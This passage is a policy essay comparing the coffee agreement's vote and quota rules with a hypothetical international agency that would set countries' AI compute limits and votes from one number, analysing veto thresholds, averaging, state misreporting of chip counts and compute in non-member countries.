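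Vietnam's export record suggests that little now depends on the figures. The International Coffee Organization's *Basis for the initial distribution of votes among exporting and importing Members* (2023) lists 11.7 million bags for 2021 and 16.9 million for 2022. The 2021–24 average is only 11.1 million, so recorded exports in 2023 and 2024 must have averaged about 8 million, unless the organization revised the earlier years. A drop that large could easily come from incomplete records. Vietnam would have a strong reason to correct any undercount if the figures determined an export quota, but at present a low figure saves it money.

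Fourteen exporters have lost their votes because of persistent arrears. Together they account for 1.3 percent of exports, and many trade so little that their five basic votes make their share of the budget far larger than their share of exports. Bolivia, for example, has 0.03 percent of exports but would owe 0.25 percent of the budget. These arrears suggest that votes alone are not worth much to small exporters. The evidence is weak, because countries such as Yemen and Venezuela have other reasons for not paying, and some exporters also lost their votes in the quota years.

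On the importers' side, the European Union has 82 percent of members' imports. The formula would give it about 795 votes, but no member may hold two-thirds of its side's votes, so it gets 666. The United States, which once held the most importer votes, no longer has any.

Under the organization's next treaty, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024), the Council must seek consensus and, if that fails, needs 70 percent of the votes of both exporting and importing members. With their 2025/26 votes, Brazil and the European Union could each block a decision alone. Other members would probably have resisted giving one member that much power when the Council was dividing export income.

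### Four ways to weaken a link

A separate base for votes, a longer averaging period and fixed weights each reduce the effect of entitlements on votes. An allocation formula fixed in advance reduces the effect of votes on entitlements. In the coffee agreement, entitlements (export quotas) mattered more than votes, so only the formula would have addressed the main source of conflict.

The organization could separate votes from entitlements by giving every member the same number of votes, as OPEC does, or by weighting votes by something else. If the new base is independent of the entitlement, a larger entitlement no longer brings more votes. However, control can shift away from the members whose participation matters most. If the coffee organization gave all 42 exporters equal votes, the 14 in arrears would have a third of the votes once they paid, enough to block a decision under a 70 percent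 rule. OPEC protects its large producers by requiring unanimity, but this also gives every small producer a veto.

A new basis for votes may also be close to the old one. The 2022 coffee agreement divides half of the proportional votes by the volume of trade and half by its value. A country with 10 percent of the volume but only 8 percent of the value would get 9 percent of these votes. This helps sellers of expensive coffee, but votes are still based on trade.

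The same treaty calculates contributions directly from trade instead of from votes, which would change how much each member pays. Under the 2025/26 distribution, the European Union owes 33.3 percent of the budget because its votes are capped. Its imports are about 45 percent of the coffee volume in that year's tables, counting only exporters' exports and importers' imports. Its contribution could therefore rise sharply without any increase in its votes.

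**A longer averaging period.** With a ten-year average, a country that exported more would wait much longer for its extra votes than under the coffee agreement's four-year average. Suppose 800 votes are divided in proportion to export shares, and one country's share rises by one percentage point at the start of a six-year treaty. The last column shows the total of that country's extra votes over the six years, counting one extra vote held for two years as two.

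| Rule for votes | Extra votes in year six | Extra votes summed over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the current share directly | 8 | 48 |
| Four-year average | 8 | 28 |
| Ten-year average | 4 | 12 |

The ten-year rule removes three-quarters of the reward within the treaty's life. Averaging also prevents sudden swings. The 2023 figures for Vietnam show how many proportional votes it would have received if the organization had counted only one year's exports:

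| Period | Recorded exports (million bags) | Share of members' exports | Proportional votes out of 790 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20.5 | 17.6% | 139 |
| 2020 | 12.5 | 11.7% | 92 |
| 2021 | 11.7 | 11.2% | 88 |
| 2022 | 16.9 | 15.8% | 124 |
| Four-year average | 15.4 | 14.1% | 112 |

But a long average smooths out lasting changes as well as bad harvests. It keeps a declining country's votes high and a growing country's votes low for years, and a growing country may respond by demanding a different formula or leaving. Mistakes also last longer, since one year of missing export records would affect four annual distributions under the present rule and ten under the longer one.

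Members could fix their votes for a term of, say, six years. Changes in entitlements would then not affect votes during the term, so governments could negotiate entitlements without recalculating their voting strength. The drawback is that several years of change would be at stake at once when the term came up for renewal. Governments that knew which years would determine the next weights would also have a reason to inflate their figures in those years.

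Much then depends on what happens to the voting weights if members fail to renew them. If the old weights continue, countries that would lose votes can delay a change, as they can at the IMF. Members agreed on the Fund's last change in shares in December 2010, but it took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress had approved it. If the weights expire instead, a deadlock could leave the organization unable to make decisions. An automatic recalculation would avoid both problems, but members would have to agree on its formula when they set up the system.

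**An allocation formula fixed in advance.** If a formula sets entitlements, extra votes do little to help a government win a larger entitlement. Governments may also agree on a formula more easily before they know whom it will favor. Keeping to it afterward is difficult. Coffee exporters kept negotiating their shares despite the treaty's formula. The IMF's formula has lasted since 2008, but it only guides quotas, and members now dispute it.

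A binding formula would have other drawbacks. It could give quota to a country that has just lost its crop, and any emergency exception would reopen the bargaining. Governments can also manipulate what the formula measures. Several OPEC members sharply raised their reported oil reserves in the 1980s, when OPEC was considering reserves as a basis for quotas, and many analysts suspect a connection. A formula that relies on government-reported figures therefore needs independent checks, which are easier to do for coffee in warehouses than for oil underground.

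## An AI agency that bases votes and compute limits on one number

An AI agency could copy the coffee agreement of 1962 by measuring each member's computing power, or compute, and using that figure to set both the member's compute limit and its votes. The recent proposals for controlling AI described below contain parts of this design, but none calculates a country's votes and its share of compute from the same number. Such an agency is therefore hypothetical, and we can only infer its effects from its rules and from what happened with coffee.

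### What the proposals say about limits and votes

Several proposals set the same compute ceiling for every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Because these limits don't vary by country, governments would have no shares of compute to negotiate. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also proposes a common threshold.

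Compute does not affect votes in Scher and colleagues' draft either. The United States and China are initially the only members of an Executive Council, which acts by consensus, and each can veto the technical staff's decisions. A related draft, *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, allows a decision by a majority of the council members present and voting when the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours.

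Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the closest proposal to basing votes and compute limits on one number. It is a work-in-progress note about building artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a joint organization. Each country's investment would determine both its votes and its share of the profits. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone and to block major ones, which need two-thirds. But investment would not determine how much compute a country may use. All members would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

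The AI Futures Project offers its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes the scenario's plan for countries to cap their total production of robots and compute, sell permits to the highest-bidding companies and let them trade the permits. The plan has no voting formula. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes its statement that a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" would in effect decide which training practices to ban. The critic objects that governments would not sign an agreement without knowing how it settles disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design. Countries with more compute would presumably have more clout, so the plan might connect compute to influence even without a formula.

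*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) also describes a permit system. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Christoph does not discuss votes for governments.

A real agency might still weight votes by compute. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* finds that weighted voting makes it easier to get powerful states to join, but also makes weaker states easier to exploit. It notes that the International Seabed Authority, which has no weighted voting, failed to get the United States to join. Compute would be an obvious weight because it is easier to count than most aspects of AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists measurability as one reason to base verification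 on compute.

No such agency is close to existing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described international compute proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. In July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) wrote that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist. The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing AI dialogue between the United States and China to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, which would come well before any division of compute. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that United Nations talks produce a framework for fairer access to compute, a different aim from limiting it.

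### Three members and one number

Suppose the agency has three members. A has 50 percent of the compute allowances, B has 30 percent and C has 20 percent, and each member's share of the votes equals its share of the allowances. Changing the allowances takes two-thirds of the votes. The members consider moving five percentage points of the allowances from A to B.

| Votes of A, B and C | A and B together | A and C together | B and C together | Who can block alone |
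|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 80, passes | 70, passes | 50, fails | A |
| 45, 35, 20 | 80, passes | 65, fails | 55, fails | A and B |

B gains five points of compute and the power to block every later revision, including one that would return those points. A could previously choose between two partners but now needs B. C keeps all its compute and votes but loses its influence, because no decision depends on it any more. Its Shapley value, the measure of voting power that Bates and Lien applied to coffee, falls from one-sixth to zero.

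C therefore has a reason to oppose a deal that would not reduce its compute. It cannot stop the deal, since A and B have 80 percent of the votes, but A also has a reason to refuse. A might be willing to give up five points of compute for a few years, but not control of the next revision.

If the transfer gives B three points, A and C still have 67 percent of the votes and can pass a revision without B, but if it gives B four, they have 66 percent and cannot. The fourth point gives B about as much compute as the third but also a veto, so the members would probably bargain hardest over that point.

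Now suppose the votes are set separately and stay at 50, 30 and 20 when the compute allowances change to 45, 35 and 20. B gets the same extra compute but no veto. A is more willing to give up the five points because it and C can later take them back. That possibility also makes the offer worth less to B, which might want a guarantee that its new allowance will last for a fixed number of years. B's concern is a smaller obstacle to a deal than the veto was.

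A four-year average, like the one in the 1983 coffee agreement, would only postpone B's veto. If total compute stays constant, B's average share reaches 33.75 percent after three full years, just over the one-third it needs for a veto.

If the total is 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any chip's speed as a number of H100s, five points is a million of them. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so at that price the five points would let B install about $31 billion of hardware. As with coffee, the material gain alone would explain why a government wanted a larger share. The votes would probably matter more than they did in the coffee disputes of the 1980s, because a government would get them immediately and they could also decide inspections and safety rules.

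### What members would report

If allowances are proportional to the compute each member has on a reference date, every member gains by having, or appearing to have, more on that date. Suppose the 20 million H100-equivalents are divided as before, and B reports 1.1 million more than it has. The agency keeps the total at 20 million and divides it according to the reports.

| Member | Actual compute (million H100-equivalents) | Reported compute | Share of allowances and votes | New allowance |
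|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 10.0 | 47.4% | 9.48 |
| B | 6.0 | 7.1 | 33.6% | 6.73 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 19.0% | 3.79 |

The false report lets B install another 730,000 H100-equivalents and gives it a veto. If votes were based on something else, B would still have a reason to exaggerate, but only to get more compute.

Reporting chips that don't exist would be risky, because inspectors can ask to see them. Buying real chips before the reference date is safer and has the same effect on the shares. A treaty that announced such a date in advance could set off the buildup it was meant to prevent. Members could also keep obsolete chips in the count. Scher and colleagues would count broken or surplus chips as working until officials certify their destruction, which makes it harder to hide good chips as scrap. If shares depended on the count, the same rule would reward members for delaying the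 scrapping.

A reference date in the past would prevent a last-minute buildup but would rely on poor records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites research by Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI located the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, so the uncertainty could be as large as B's exaggeration.

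According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would publicly declare its compute at the start of the plan. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that governments would have to trust these first declarations. That trust would be harder to build if the declarations also fixed each country's future votes.

The members would also have to decide whether a data center's compute counts toward the country where it is located or the country whose companies own it. If A's companies own two million of the H100-equivalents in C, counting by location gives C 20 percent of the total, while counting by ownership gives C 10 percent and A 60 percent. Attribution was simpler for coffee, because a certificate of origin showed where each bag came from.

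If all three members inflate their figures by a fifth, their shares stay the same, but an agency that bases the total compute limit on their reports will set it a fifth too high. The coffee delegates of 1962 made a similar mistake. Christoph describes another in the European Union's carbon market, where regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed.

Under a uniform ceiling, every member faces the same compute limit, so reporting more compute does not raise a member's allowance. A government near the limit has an incentive to underreport so that it appears compliant. If votes depend on reported compute, that government also has an incentive to overreport to gain votes.

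These incentives may not cancel out, because a limit on training runs and a count of chips are different numbers. A government could report all its chips to gain votes and understate what it did with them. Ten thousand H100s running at half their rated speed would reach Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half days. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot facilities of about that size but might miss smaller ones.

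If the ceiling applies to the number of chips itself, a government that misreports has to use the same false figure for both its votes and its limit. Suppose each member may have eight million H100-equivalents. A member with ten million would report eight million to avoid a penalty, while a member with six million might also report eight million to gain votes. The reports would cluster at or just below the limit and reveal little about how many chips each member had. If votes depended on something else, members would have a reason to understate their chips but not to exaggerate them, and inspectors would know to look for understatement.

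**Permits that companies can trade.** Auctioning permits removes the reward for building before a reference date, since past compute earns no free permits. But if a country's votes depended on the permits its companies held, a private sale could change control of the agency. If a company in country A sold permits to a company in country B, B might gain a veto. Governments would then want to approve such sales or subsidize purchases, and either would make the market worse at directing compute to its most valuable uses.

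Charging members in proportion to their votes, as the coffee organization did, would discourage exaggeration only slightly. With a hypothetical agency budget of $1 billion a year, five more points would cost B $50 million a year, which is very little compared with $31 billion of hardware. The charge would have to be many times larger to change what B reports.

### Compute in countries that do not join

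A country that has used up its compute allowance could have its companies build data centers in a state outside the agency, much as coffee exporters sold their surplus to non-members. Suppose B has its full allowance of six million H100-equivalents at home, its companies want two million more abroad, and the other members' compute stays the same.

| How the agency counts B's compute abroad | Total compute B's companies can use | B's share of votes |
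|---|---|---|
| Toward neither the limit nor votes | 8 million | 30% |
| Toward votes only | 8 million | 36.4% |
| Toward both | 6 million | 30% |

The coffee agreement used the first rule, which leaves a way around the limit. The second rule rewards B for getting around it. The third prevents this when B's own companies own the data centers, if the agency can find out who owns them, but it doesn't cover compute that the outside state owns and rents to those companies.

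Renting computing power abroad would be harder to stop than coffee smuggling. Diverted coffee had to pass through customs in the importing country, whereas a company can send data to a foreign data center and receive the results over the internet. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips, and only one restricts non-members' access to cloud computing.

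Some proposals would try to keep chips away from non-members altogether. Scher and colleagues would deny them chips and the equipment to make them, and Forethought would reserve the right to buy frontier chips for members. This should be easier than controlling coffee, which grows in dozens of countries. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

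A compute formula would give few votes to the governments needed to exclude non-members. Taiwan and the Netherlands could decide whether anyone got new chips, but the formula would count only the chips installed on their territory or owned by their companies. Large coffee exporters, by contrast, held votes roughly in line with the supply they controlled. Taiwan might not even have a seat. Forethought leaves it out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join, while Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without signing.

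Commercial pressure could also move chips to countries outside the agency. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that largely removing American export controls for countries other than China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue and speed the move of AI infrastructure to places such as the Gulf states. A strict limit on the agency's members would make it more profitable to build in non-member countries.

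### One total for different chips and uses

A single compute total can hide a shortage or an excess of one kind of compute, as the average coffee price did for kinds of coffee. AI developers use chips both to train models and to run finished ones, which is called inference. Suppose members use 5 million of their 20 million H100-equivalents for training, and the agency wants to reduce that to 4 million. If it can only cut everyone's compute by the same percentage, and members keep the same mix of uses, it has to cut the total by a fifth, or 4 million H100-equivalents. Of those, 3 million were used for something other than training, perhaps in hospitals or banks.

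A separate limit on training would avoid this, much as selective quotas let the coffee organization adjust each type separately. Plan A already separates some uses. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would allow 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that keep no record of what users type, and 100 billion for services with no such privacy. It also treats consumer chips separately, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and would consider limiting or redesigning them only if production seemed likely to roughly double.

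With separate limits, the agency would have to choose which total determines votes. If votes were based on all compute, a country with large inference centers and no training could help decide everyone else's training limits. If they were based on training compute alone, the agency would reward the activity it was trying to restrain.

The measure also favors some chips over others. Scher and colleagues compare chips mainly by operations per second. They acknowledge that memory also matters for training, but consider it less important. A country whose chips are fast but have little memory could get as many votes as one whose chips are much better for training, and each would have a reason to argue for the measure that suited its own hardware.

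Inspectors could tell Robusta from Arabica, and a grower could not turn one into the other. Many AI chips, however, can switch from inference to training as soon as their owner loads different software. The agency would therefore have to monitor how chips were used as well as count them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that on-chip metering and privacy-preserving verification are not yet good enough for this. Until they are, separate limits on training and inference would depend on physical inspections or members' own reports.

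### Where the comparison is weak

AI hardware changes within a few years, much faster than coffee production could, and this weakens even the averaging rule. If a country doubles its compute every year, from one million H100-equivalents to two, four and then eight million, the last year makes up 53 percent of the four-year total, compared with 25 percent if its compute is steady. An average that delayed new votes for coffee exporters would therefore delay them much less for a country whose compute was growing fast. A strict limit on compute would slow that growth and make the delay more like the one for coffee exporters.

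Better algorithms also let the holder of a fixed compute allowance train more capable models over time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Members might therefore have to revise the limits often, which would make a veto over revisions more valuable than it was in a coffee council whose shares barely changed.

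Compute also has far fewer major holders. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If votes had followed that share, the United States could have met a two-thirds requirement alone. The 1.12 million chips attributed to China are about 5.5 percent of the world total, so China could not have blocked a decision.

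Capping each member's votes at 40 percent, as the coffee agreement did, would not have solved this, because the United States could still have blocked every decision alone. If the other countries had divided the remaining 60 percent in proportion to their compute, China would have had about 13 percent. China seems unlikely to accept a binding limit on those terms, and Scher and colleagues' draft instead gives the two governments equal vetoes. An agency that weights votes by compute is easier to imagine among American allies, or after compute has spread more evenly.

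The purposes also differ. Coffee exporters restricted sales to earn more, and one country's extra shipments cost the others only money. Governments would limit AI compute mainly to prevent a disaster, so a member that took the danger seriously could want a low total even if it got less compute itself. One hidden violation could also do far more harm than a smuggled shipment of coffee.

National Institute for Public Policy (2026) goes further and argues that the arms control method of counting and capping does not fit AI at all, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its industrial inputs. If that is right, coffee may be a better comparison than missiles in one respect, because the agreement divided a commercial good that its members had good reason to keep producing. They disputed their shares for as long as the quotas lasted.
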